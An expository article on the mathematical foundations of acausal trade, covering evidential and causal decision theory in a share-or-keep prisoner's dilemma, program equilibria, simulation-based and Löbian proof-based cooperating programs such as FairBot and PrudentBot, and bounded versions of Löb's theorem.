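# Mathematical foundations of acausal trade between causally disconnected agents

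## What acausal trade is and what a rigorous account must supply

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents with no causal contact, in which each benefits the other because it infers that the other does the same. Neither can send a message, deliver goods, check that the other has kept its side of the trade, or punish a breach. Each works out what the other probably wants and will probably do, and acts on that. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most discussion has been informal. Some philosophers think such an exchange could never be rational, and those who disagree have not agreed on a mathematical definition.

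*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates how two agents can trade even though nothing passes between them. One agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where hardly any suffering remains. The other cares about art and interesting lives, and its world is full of both but also contains a great deal of misery that it could easily relieve. Each can do far more for the other's aims than for its own. If both do so, both do better by their own standards, though neither will ever see the result. Each benefits from events in a place it cares about but cannot reach, so an agent with no interest in distant places cannot benefit in this way.

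Two agents are causally disconnected if neither can send signals to the other or affect what happens to it through any physical process. The usual example is agents in regions of space too far apart for light to pass between them. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, distinguishes this from playing a game against a copy of oneself in the next room. The player will meet that copy afterwards, which can affect what it was wise to do, but will never meet a copy in another universe. Armstrong reserves the phrase "fully" acausal trade for the second case, which is harder to formalize because nothing that happens later can help sustain the bargain.

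### The share-or-keep game

A simple game illustrates the difficulties. Two causally disconnected agents each choose once, either to share or to keep. Sharing gives 2 units of value to oneself and 2 to the other agent, while keeping gives 3 to oneself and 0 to the other. Each cell below lists the first agent's total, then the second's.

| | Second agent shares | Second agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
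| **First agent shares** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **First agent keeps** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets one unit more by keeping than by sharing. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other shares, and 3 rather than 2 if the other keeps. Game theorists say that keeping *dominates* sharing. But if both agents keep, they get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by sharing.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name comes from a story about prison sentences that Albert Tucker devised to explain a game Flood and Dresher had tried out on two colleagues in 1950. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the dilemma by the order of a player's payoffs: defecting alone gives the highest, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection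 and cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 5, 4, 3 and 2.

The standard solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others stay fixed. In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to keep. If both share, either agent could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by keeping instead. A defender of acausal trade denies that an agent is entitled to hold the other's choice fixed, as this definition does, when it considers changing its own.

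Computer programs can cooperate in a single round if each receives the other's source code before it acts, but this well-understood method does not apply directly to causally disconnected agents. Suppose each of two players submits a program that cooperates if the code it receives is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that programs can even be designed to cooperate, provably and without being open to exploitation, when they are not copies. But a program that reads another's code has received something from it, and disconnected agents receive nothing from each other. A disconnected agent may have a theory of what the other is like, but it cannot check that theory against the actual agent.

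Duclaux and colleagues analyze both ends of this scale. When each program sees exactly which program it faces, new equilibria appear, including cooperative ones. When a program's input is the same whatever the opponent has submitted, each player is effectively choosing an action in the original game, so the only equilibrium in share-or-keep is for both to keep. Theorems about programs that read each other therefore cannot simply be carried over to disconnected agents. However, the result does not prove that disconnected agents must keep, because it uses Nash equilibrium, which assumes that changing one player's program leaves the other's unchanged.

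### When sharing pays

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a good decision on this view as one that "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". A disconnected agent's act has no effect on the other's choice, so an agent following CDT uses the same probability *s* that the other shares for both acts. Sharing is then worth 2 + 2*s* and keeping 3 + 2*s*, so keeping is better by 1 for every value of *s*.

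Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on taking it. One's own choice may be evidence about the other's, so two probabilities are needed. Let *q* be the chance that the other shares given that I share, and *r* the chance that it shares given that I keep. Then

value of sharing = 2 + 2*q*
value of keeping = 3 + 2*r*

and EDT shares when 2 + 2*q* > 3 + 2*r*, that is, when

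***q* − *r* > 1/2.**

An agent that shares gives up 1 unit and receives 2 if the other agent also shares. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the other agent is more than 50 percentage points more likely to share when the first agent shares than when it keeps. The overall probability that the other agent shares does not matter, so an agent that is 95% sure the other will share regardless of its own choice should keep.

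Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reached the same condition by another route. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a visible thousand dollars, and also receives a million if and only if a predictor foresaw that they would leave the thousand. Lewis pointed out that a fellow prisoner can serve as the predictor. He averaged the probability that the prediction is right if one leaves the thousand and the probability that it is right if one takes it. He showed that EDT declines the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the small prize divided by the large one. With a thousand and a million dollars, the threshold is 0.5005, barely above chance. In share-or-keep, *k* is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. Since the two probabilities are *q* and 1 − *r*, an average above 3/4 is equivalent to *q* − *r* above 1/2.

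Lewis would keep no matter how alike the two prisoners were or how sure they were of deciding alike. He argued that keeping leaves each prisoner one unit better off because it does not affect what the other does. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, replied with a perfectly symmetrical universe in which a man has a mirror-image double. The man does not cause his double to throw a stone, but he can ensure that the double throws one by throwing one himself. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and held that it is as good as causation for getting results, so that the dominance argument mistakenly assumes the two choices are unconnected. He thought the point also held for imperfect copies, and was willing to cooperate with a replica that erred 8% of the time, or even 49% if the stakes were lopsided enough. Share-or-keep does not allow an error rate as high as 49%, because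 if the other agent mismatches one's choice with probability *e* either way, *q* − *r* is 1 − 2*e*, and sharing has the higher expected payoff only when *e* is below a quarter.

No theorem will settle the disagreement between Lewis and Leslie, because they could agree on every probability in the game and still disagree about which ones a rational agent should use. A formal account should specify which probabilities it uses and where they come from.

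Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known argument that the choices of strangers might be linked. In a 1983 essay, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he described a letter asking twenty friends to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, for real money and without consulting anyone. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter reasoned that if logic determines an answer at all, it determines the same one for everybody, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. He concluded that the only possible outcomes were all cooperating and all defecting, and that the first was better. He called players who reason in this way, and count on one another to do so, *superrational*. In the notation above, they have *q* = 1 and *r* = 0.

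Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators had other reasons, and one did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The result suggests that clever people in the same situation need not have a *q* near 1. It hardly refutes an argument about ideal reasoners, though, and Hofstadter regretted not having stressed the players' rationality in the letter.

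So far the other agent certainly exists. Suppose instead that it exists only with probability *p*, and that one's own choice is no evidence about this. Sharing is then worth 2 + 2*pq* and keeping 3 + 2*pr*, so EDT shares when

***p*(*q* − *r*) > 1/2.**

Sharing is not worthwhile, even with a perfect copy, unless the copy is more likely than not to exist. If *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2, an agent should share when *p* is 0.9 and keep when *p* is 0.6.

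The threshold of 1/2 is specific to this game, and it can be much lower when there are more agents. Oesterheld discusses a twenty-player game in which cooperating adds $2 to every other player's payoff and defecting adds $5 to one's own. The condition for cooperating is then 38(*q* − *r*) > 5, which a difference of about 0.13 satisfies. He also imagines a billion agents, each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do, so that by cooperating we would expect ten million more cooperators. A weak link to many agents may therefore favor cooperation more than a strong link to one, provided the link exists.

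### Five requirements

The inequality is easy to derive because it assumes so much. It treats *p*, *q* and *r* as known numbers and assumes that both agents understand "share" in the same way. A rigorous theory of acausal trade must justify each of these assumptions, and it must supply five things.

A rigorous account needs *defined outcomes*, because "the chance that the other shares" has no meaning unless mutual prediction ends in a definite result. Suppose both agents adopt the natural policy for a trader, which is to share if and only if the other shares. To decide, the first must predict what the second does, which depends on what the first does. Oesterheld names this infinite loop as the main technical difficulty of acausal trade between agents that model each other. Accepting any outcome consistent with both policies does not settle the result, since they could both share or both keep.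 If the second agent instead shares if and only if the first keeps, no outcome is consistent.

The second need is a *defined value of alternatives*, because EDT has to compare the act the agent takes with the one it does not take. By the usual definition, *r* is the probability that I keep and the other shares, divided by the probability that I keep. If an agent is certain that it will share, its probability of keeping is zero and *r* is undefined. The problem is worst for agents whose choice is a matter of calculation, which are the agents Hofstadter had in mind. If logic compels sharing, then asking "what if I kept?" is like asking what would follow if 507 divided by 13 were 49. Functional and updateless decision theory have an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm is run or predicted. They face the same question about the outputs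 the algorithm does not give.

A rigorous account must also explain *dependence without inspection*, or why *q* should differ from *r* when neither agent can observe the other. The clearest case is identical source code. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) opens with two such artificial agents, whose actions are strong evidence about each other although they cannot interact. When the code differs, the evidence has to come from similarity in how the agents reason, and Oesterheld concedes that the general principles here are hard to specify. He does offer one rule: acting for a certain reason is no evidence about agents who are not moved by that reason. For example, cooperating on superrational grounds is no evidence about people who dismiss superrationality.

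Repeated observation would not simply reveal the size of the link either. As Oesterheld notes, two similar agents who made the same choice every time would show no correlation in the record, because neither choice would ever vary. The dependence comes from someone's uncertainty about the choices, and it disappears if they know too much. In another of his stories, a postal worker who can predict the players almost perfectly tells one of them that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. She can now learn almost nothing more about the others from her own choice, so *q* and *r* become nearly equal and EDT recommends defecting. A trader therefore has to know enough about its partner to link the two choices, but not so much that it already knows what the partner will do.

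A theory must also provide *beliefs about who exists* and what they want. A disconnected agent cannot observe *p*, so the theory must supply another basis for it. The 2 units that sharing gives the other agent are just as uncertain, because that figure assumes the giver has correctly guessed what the other values. Differences in values also matter. In Treutlein's model, agents who are certain that everyone else shares their values and circumstances have nothing to trade.

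Finally, a rigorous account must supply *a way to settle the terms*. This problem does not show up in share-or-keep, which allows only one bargain. Suppose instead that each agent can share to any degree between 0 and 1, and that giving *x* lowers its own payoff by *x* and raises the other's by 2*x*. If the first gives *x* and the second gives *y*, their payoffs are 3 − *x* + 2*y* and 3 − *y* + 2*x*. Both do better than 3 whenever *y* lies between half of *x* and twice *x*, so there is a continuum of acceptable bargains. If the first agent gives 1 and the second gives 0.6, they get 3.2 and 4.4; the reverse bargain yields 4.4 and 3.2. Each agent will find reasons for the bargain that suits it, and they cannot discuss it. If each gives 0.6 in the hope of receiving 1, both get 3.6, which is better than 3 but less than the 4 each would get if both shared fully.

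Game theorists know this difficulty from *folk theorems*, which show that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, so the equilibrium concept does not select one. The original folk theorems concern games repeated indefinitely, where the threat of later punishment can sustain almost any division of the gains. Disconnected agents have no later rounds, but Treutlein proves a folk theorem for them using a notion of equilibrium designed for choices that are evidence about each other. Under this notion, every outcome that is better for all agents than a Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium. Proving that cooperation is *an* equilibrium therefore gives an agent little guidance, because the agent must still work out which of the many possible bargains its unseen partner is keeping to.

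## Program equilibrium: agents that compare or simulate each other's code

Program games model exactly how each agent's choice in a single round can depend on the other's. They do not describe causally disconnected agents, because each program reads the other's code. But the model defines every term precisely, so it shows which of the five requirements agents can meet by reading each other's code, and which remain a problem even when all the code is visible.

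### The program game

A program game starts from an ordinary *base game*, such as share-or-keep, in which each player *i* has a set of actions and a payoff function *u*ᵢ. Instead of acting directly, each player submits a program from some permitted set. The program takes the other player's source code as input and outputs an action, possibly at random. Write *p*₁(*p*₂) for the action that program *p*₁ outputs when its input is *p*₂. Player *i*'s payoff in the program game is then

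*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = the expected value of *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)).

A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player can raise its own *U*ᵢ by changing only its own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, but the actions the programs choose need not be a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

The name comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), but the idea is older. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit J. V. Howard with introducing it in 1988. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) trace its best-known program to Preston McAfee in 1984, and also find that program in Howard's paper and in a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein.

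The payoff formula is undefined if a program runs forever. Tennenholtz avoided this by using a programming language without loops, so every program halts and every outcome is defined. A player can therefore compare *U*ᵢ for any two programs it might submit. But the player making this comparison is outside the game, writing the code. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that the approach assumes rational designers and sidesteps how the agent itself should reason. An agent considering an acausal trade is in the program's position, and probably nobody wrote it with this partner in mind.

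### Programs that look for a copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma is the copy-matching program from the previous section. It works because a computer can both run a program and compare it, as a file, with other files. In share-or-keep, two players who submit this program get 4 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 3, so this is a program equilibrium. The worse equilibrium, in which both programs always keep, also remains, because nothing a player submits in place of one will make the other share.

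Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem: a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if the players can obtain them by each choosing an action or by each randomizing independently. They are individually rational if every player gets at least its *minimax* payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In Tennenholtz's proof, all players submit the same text, which lists a target strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, the programs play the targets. If only player *i*'s text differs, the others play the strategies that hold *i* to its minimax payoff, so *i* gains nothing by deviating.

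The minimax payoff in share-or-keep is 3, because the other player can keep and the best reply is to keep as well. Sharing with some probability gives the same expected payoffs as sharing to that degree, so the same continuum of bargains remains. For example, one player may always share while the other shares only 60% of the time. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would always keep if the first player's program had any other text. Therefore, even when both programs can read each other's full code, this does not determine which bargain the players reach.

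These equilibria are also very fragile. Comments in code are notes for human readers and don't affect what the program does. But if one player changes a comment, the two texts no longer match, both programs keep, and the payoffs fall from 4 each to 3 each. In the podcast episode *49* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space would have the same effect. So would writing "if the programs differ, keep; otherwise share" in place of the original wording. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but disconnected agents cannot.

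Oesterheld also told Filan that this literature has no formal definition of robustness. Nash equilibrium does not distinguish a program that fails because of a stray space from one that tolerates it, and the argument for the more tolerant programs relies on intuition and examples.

### Programs that run each other

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious design is a program that runs the other program, gives it its own code as input, and copies the result. This works if only one player uses it. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs an action. Any two agents who try to predict each other risk the same infinite loop.

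Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way out. His program shares outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a chance ε of ending it. The number *N* of nested simulations then satisfies

P(*N* = *n*) = ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, with average (1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.01, a program runs 99 nested simulations on average, and 300 or more about 5% of the time. The chain ends with probability 1, and the last program in it always shares. Every program further up copies that move, so both players share and get 4 each. A smaller ε increases the average computing time but doesn't change the payoffs.

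To check that this is an equilibrium in share-or-keep, suppose one player submits some other program, which shares with probability *s* when it faces Oesterheld's. His program then shares with probability ε + (1 − ε)*s*, and the deviating player expects

3 − *s* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*s*] = 3 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*s*.

This rises with *s* whenever ε is below 1/2, so the player does best with a program that always shares. At ε = 0.01, a program that always keeps earns 3.02 and leaves its opponent with 2.99. The limit on ε is the earlier condition *q* − *r* > 1/2, since a player facing Oesterheld's program has *q* = 1 and *r* = ε. The two choices are linked here because one program runs the other, so explaining the link doesn't require similarity or superrationality.

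Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε case corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a previous round. He generalizes this to other two-player games by turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for a single round, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them.

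Spaces and comments make no difference to such a program, and two players who choose different values of ε still share. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examines whether robust programs of different designs also cooperate with each other. He told Filan that his program cooperates with a program that shares if it can prove a suitable statement about its opponent.

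One drawback is that the program also shares with an opponent that shares no matter what, so it gets 4 when it could have had 5. Oesterheld thought this was hard to fix. The program would need to establish whether its opponent would still share if the program kept, but it produces only one output, and reasoning about the other output involves "conditioning on something that might be false". The value of alternatives is well defined for the player choosing a program, but defining it is again a problem for the program itself.

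### More than two players

With three players, a program generally has to check both others, and a small ε no longer stops the loop. If each program simulates both others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, those start 4(1 − ε)² more, and the number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that for ε below 1/2 the process halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε = 0.01.

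To make all the simulations stop at the same point, every program receives the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, giving them the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. For example, if the fourth number is the first one below ε, the program obtains a simulated history of three rounds and chooses its action as a player in a repeated game would after those rounds. A program can't tell a shortened sequence from a full one, so it can't behave well only when another program is simulating it.

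With this shared sequence, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. Their programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. These include payoffs that require players to coordinate their actions through a common coin toss, which Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out. The programs would take infinitely long on average if they repeated every simulation, but they finish in finite expected time if they store and reuse results.

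The theorem fails if each program has only its own private random numbers. Each program still simulates a history, but the histories differ. One player's simulation may show a third player defecting while the second player's does not, so the two fail to punish the defector together. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. The first pirate can take 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. If the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, the other two detect this independently, and the defector can expect at least 10.66 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only by running each other can achieve full cooperation in this game, provided that none may refuse to halt as a punishment.

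Share-or-keep does not have this problem. Each player gets 2 or 3 from its own action, plus 2 or 0 from the other player's. Cooper and colleagues show that in games whose payoffs add up in this way, with any number of players, private randomness is enough to reach all feasible payoffs above the minimax level. Because the payoffs add, expected payoffs depend on how often each player shares, not on whether the players share on the same occasions. A trade in which each contribution is worthless without the other would not have this form.

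Running more simulations can sometimes make up for the lack of shared randomness. In another of their examples, one player can keep $3 or send it to a second player, who receives double and then returns either $4 or nothing. Suppose the second player's program returns nothing with probability *g*. If the sender's program simulates it once and sends the $3 only if the simulation returns $4, the second player's expected payoff is (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*). At *g* = 1/4 this is $2.25, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4. If the sender's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the second player's expected payoff is (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*), which is never more than $2. The exact set of payoffs such programs can reach is still an open question.

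### Shared randomness without contact

Agents who have never been in contact could use a random signal that reached both of them from the same source as their shared random sequence, since causal disconnection does not rule out a common past. But each agent would have to guess which signal the other was using and how the other turned it into numbers. Filan had the same worry about ordinary public sources of randomness, since there are so many. Oesterheld replied that programs with slightly different values of ε would still halt, but agreed that reaching the intended payoffs takes coordination on the details.

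Each agent could instead compute a standard sequence, such as the digits of π, without needing a signal. But a program could check whether its input began with the first digit. If it did, the program would not be inside a simulation, and it could keep while its simulated versions all shared. Cooper and colleagues consider a better method, in which each player puts a random seed in its program and the programs combine the seeds to generate a sequence. A finite seed allows only a limited number of simulated rounds, and a program that could detect the last round could safely defect. They hope that a long seed would make this too difficult to exploit. However, combining the seeds requires access to both programs, which disconnected agents do not have.

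Private randomness therefore seems the more natural assumption for disconnected agents, and it is enough for share-or-keep. The larger obstacle is that each program in these theorems runs the other's actual code, whereas a disconnected agent can run only its guess at that code.

### Programs with continuous parameters

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace programs with lists of numbers, like the parameters of a neural network. Each player chooses its parameters, and a fixed continuous function turns both players' parameters into a probability for each action. No program runs another, so no loop can arise. They prove that an equilibrium always exists if players may randomize over their parameters.

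In their simplest version, each player *i* chooses one number θᵢ between −*B* and *B*, and shares with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θⱼ is the other player's number, and γ measures how strongly one player's behavior responds to the other's number. Each player starts with a number near zero and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Todorov and colleagues prove that the players move toward sharing if γ is above a threshold and toward keeping if it is below. In share-or-keep, the threshold is 1/2. If a small change in θ₁ makes the first player more likely to share by an amount *d*, it makes the second player more likely to share by γ*d*. The first player loses *d* and gains 2γ*d*, so the change raises the first player's payoff when γ exceeds 1/2. This is the earlier condition on *q* − *r*, applied to small adjustments.

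Passing the threshold does not guarantee an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 3/7, Todorov and colleagues set γ to 0.7 and *B* to 5. They found that when both players were at 5, either could gain about 1 unit by lowering its own number. At γ = 1.5, neither could gain. Share-or-keep behaves the same way. With γ at 0.7 and both numbers at 5, each player gets almost exactly 4. A player who drops to −5 gets about 4.45, because it shares only 18% of the time while the other still shares 82% of the time. The other player's probability of sharing hardly falls at first because the curve σ is nearly flat at high values.

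They also tested small neural networks, for which the relevant quantity is a player's sensitivity to the other player's parameter divided by its sensitivity to its own. When the players could also learn this ratio, those that started above the threshold reached cooperation, but those that started with both sensitivities at zero did not reliably do so. All these results assume that each player's behavior depends directly on the other's real parameters. Between disconnected agents, changing one agent's parameters does not affect the other's behavior, so γ is 0 and selfish adjustment leads both to keep.

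## Cooperation by proof: Löb's theorem and its bounded versions

A program can also find out what another program will do by proving it. Two programs that each wait for a proof of the other's cooperation will both cooperate, despite the apparent circularity and without the random stopping that Oesterheld's simulating program relies on. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

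### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Its sentences are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to give every sentence and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. The same trick works for programs. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of A". Write PA ⊢ A for the claim, made from outside the theory, that such a proof exists. PA can use □A as a line in its own proofs, and three facts govern how it does so:

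- If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if A is provable, then A" only for sentences A that it can prove anyway, even though its proofs are supposed to be reliable. When A is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

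The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which Gödel's methods supply, such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). Assume that PA proves □A → A. Then PA proves each of these lines:

| | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ψ → □(□ψ → A) | ψ implies □ψ → A |
| 2 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) | □ distributes over the implication |
| 3 | □ψ → □□ψ | the last of the three facts |
| 4 | □ψ → □A | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → A | the assumption |
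| 6 | ψ | line 5 is equivalent to ψ |
| 7 | □ψ | PA has just proved ψ |
| 8 | A | lines 5 and 7 |

### Why two FairBots share

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot. FairBot receives the other program's code, shares if PA proves that the other program shares with it, and keeps otherwise. When two FairBots meet, this rule seems consistent both with the two sharing and with the two keeping. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they share.

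The two programs need not have the same text. Let A be "the first FairBot shares with the second" and B be "the second FairBot shares with the first". PA proves:

| | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□B → A) ∧ (□A → B) | how the programs work |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of both is a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem |

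So a proof that both programs share exists, each program finds it, and both share. Neither has to make a first move.

The argument leads to sharing because FairBot shares if it finds a proof that the other program will share, and keeps otherwise. A program with the opposite default shares unless it can prove that the other will keep. Two such programs both keep, by the same derivation with the actions exchanged, even though each looks more generous than FairBot.

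If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never shares with a program that keeps. In share-or-keep, a player facing FairBot gets 4 if both share and at most 3 otherwise, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. This equilibrium holds under far more variation in the programs than one based on matching text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still share, as do some FairBots that search for proofs in different theories. The theories may contradict each other, as long as both contain a common core in which the derivation can be carried out.

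### Modal agents and defined outcomes

FairBot belongs to a class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent decides only by whether certain statements about its opponent's actions are provable. Formally, X is a modal agent if, for every opponent Z,

X shares with Z ↔ φ(Z shares with X, Z shares with Y₁, …, Z shares with Yₙ).

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, and φ is a formula built from □ and ordinary logical connectives, with every statement about Z inside a □. For FairBot, φ(*p*) is □*p*.

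When two modal agents meet, each one's formula refers to the other's action. Substituting one formula into the other gives an equation *p* ↔ *F*(*p*) in which *p* appears only inside a □. A theorem of provability logic, the logic of how □ behaves, shows that every such equation has a solution and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Every match between modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome, which satisfies the requirement of defined outcomes.

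This works because the agents act only on provable statements. In the earlier example, one agent shared if and only if the other shared, the other shared if and only if the first kept, and no outcome was consistent with both policies. Suppose instead that X shares if PA proves that Y shares, and Y shares if PA proves that X keeps. We can find their actions level by level. At level 0, every statement of the form □*p* counts as true. At each higher level, □*p* counts as true if *p* held at all lower levels. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values give the real outcome.

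| Level | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | shares | shares |
| 1 | shares | keeps |
| 2 and above | keeps | keeps |

Both keep. Y searches for a proof that X keeps, and X does keep, but PA cannot prove it, so Y keeps too. Such a proof would show that X's search fails. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that any search fails would also prove that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

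Modal agents also respond only to behavior. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike. The copy-matching program is therefore not a modal agent.

### PrudentBot

Like Oesterheld's simulating program, FairBot misses the chance to keep against a program that always shares. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot shares if two conditions hold:

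- PA proves that the other program shares with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program keeps against DefectBot, a program that always keeps.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot keeps against DefectBot, because FairBot keeps only when its search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that such a search fails. The remaining condition is that FairBot provably shares with PrudentBot, and the Löbian derivation shows that both programs share. PrudentBot also shares with itself, never shares with a program that keeps, and keeps against a program that always shares.

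PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot substitutes for a test of what the opponent would do if PrudentBot kept. That is hard to test directly because PrudentBot never both keeps and shares in the same match, so it checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, which does keep. Barasz and colleagues prove that some such outside comparison is unavoidable. A modal agent that checks only how its opponent treats the agent itself cannot share with FairBot without also sharing with the program that always shares, because both opponents provably share with it.

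The substitute can mislead PrudentBot. Suppose the opponent keeps against one particular DefectBot source file and shares with every other program. PrudentBot finds both of its proofs and shares, although it could have kept and received 5.

Barasz and colleagues use a humorous example to argue against rewarding an unconditional cooperator, which some readers may think is a virtue. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital. If not doing so counts as a choice, one can write down payoffs that make this a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return. The inequality for EDT also favors defecting against an unconditional cooperator, since *q* and *r* are then equal.

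### Why no such agent is optimal

PrudentBot improves on FairBot, but no program does best against every opponent, since for any program X there is another that shares with everyone except X. Modal agents can't punish a program for its text, but Barasz and colleagues found that three obstacles to a best program remain even among them.

If two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, there is a third modal agent that shares with one of them and keeps against the other. For example, TrollBot shares only with programs that provably share with DefectBot. This rewards foolish sharing, so PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot.

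An agent that is safe against all modal agents can still be exploited by other programs. JustBot, for example, shares with a program if that program provably shares with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because none can distinguish it from FairBot. But a program that compares program texts can share with FairBot alone, and JustBot will then share with it and get nothing back.

The remaining obstacle is a modal agent's finite predictive power. Barasz and colleagues define slower versions of FairBot that rely on ever stronger consistency assumptions. Any modal agent that keeps against DefectBot fails to reach mutual sharing with sufficiently slow versions. Barasz and colleagues do not rule out a useful definition of optimality. They think TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not formalize this as a theorem.

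They also note that in games with several attractive outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the original game into a bargaining game but do not help resolve it.

### Searches that end

FairBot searches through proofs of every length, so on a real computer it would never stop if no proof existed. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) replaces it with FairBotₖ, which searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols and defects if it finds none. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs do against each other. At first, all of them either gave the wrong answer or argued invalidly for the right one.

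The ordinary theorem does not settle the matter, because a proof may exist but be too long. The notation □ₖA means that A has a proof of at most *k* symbols in some proof system S. Critch assumes that S can represent every computable function, write the number *k* in about log *k* symbols, and use abbreviations. Critch also needs a function E such that, if A has a *k*-symbol proof, S can prove that fact in at most about E(*k*) symbols. Critch expects E(*k*) to be proportional to *k* for well-designed systems.

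**Bounded Löb theorem (2016 version).** Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that grows faster than E(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*. If S proves □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then S proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some threshold.

The proof follows the eight lines above while keeping track of proof length. Its central idea is to use one general proof for all large budgets. If S has a single proof that ψ(*k*) holds for all large *k*, applying it to a particular *k* takes little more than writing *k* down. A million has only 20 binary digits, so a program with a budget of a million symbols needs few of them beyond the general proof. With a very small budget, the general proof does not fit and both programs keep.

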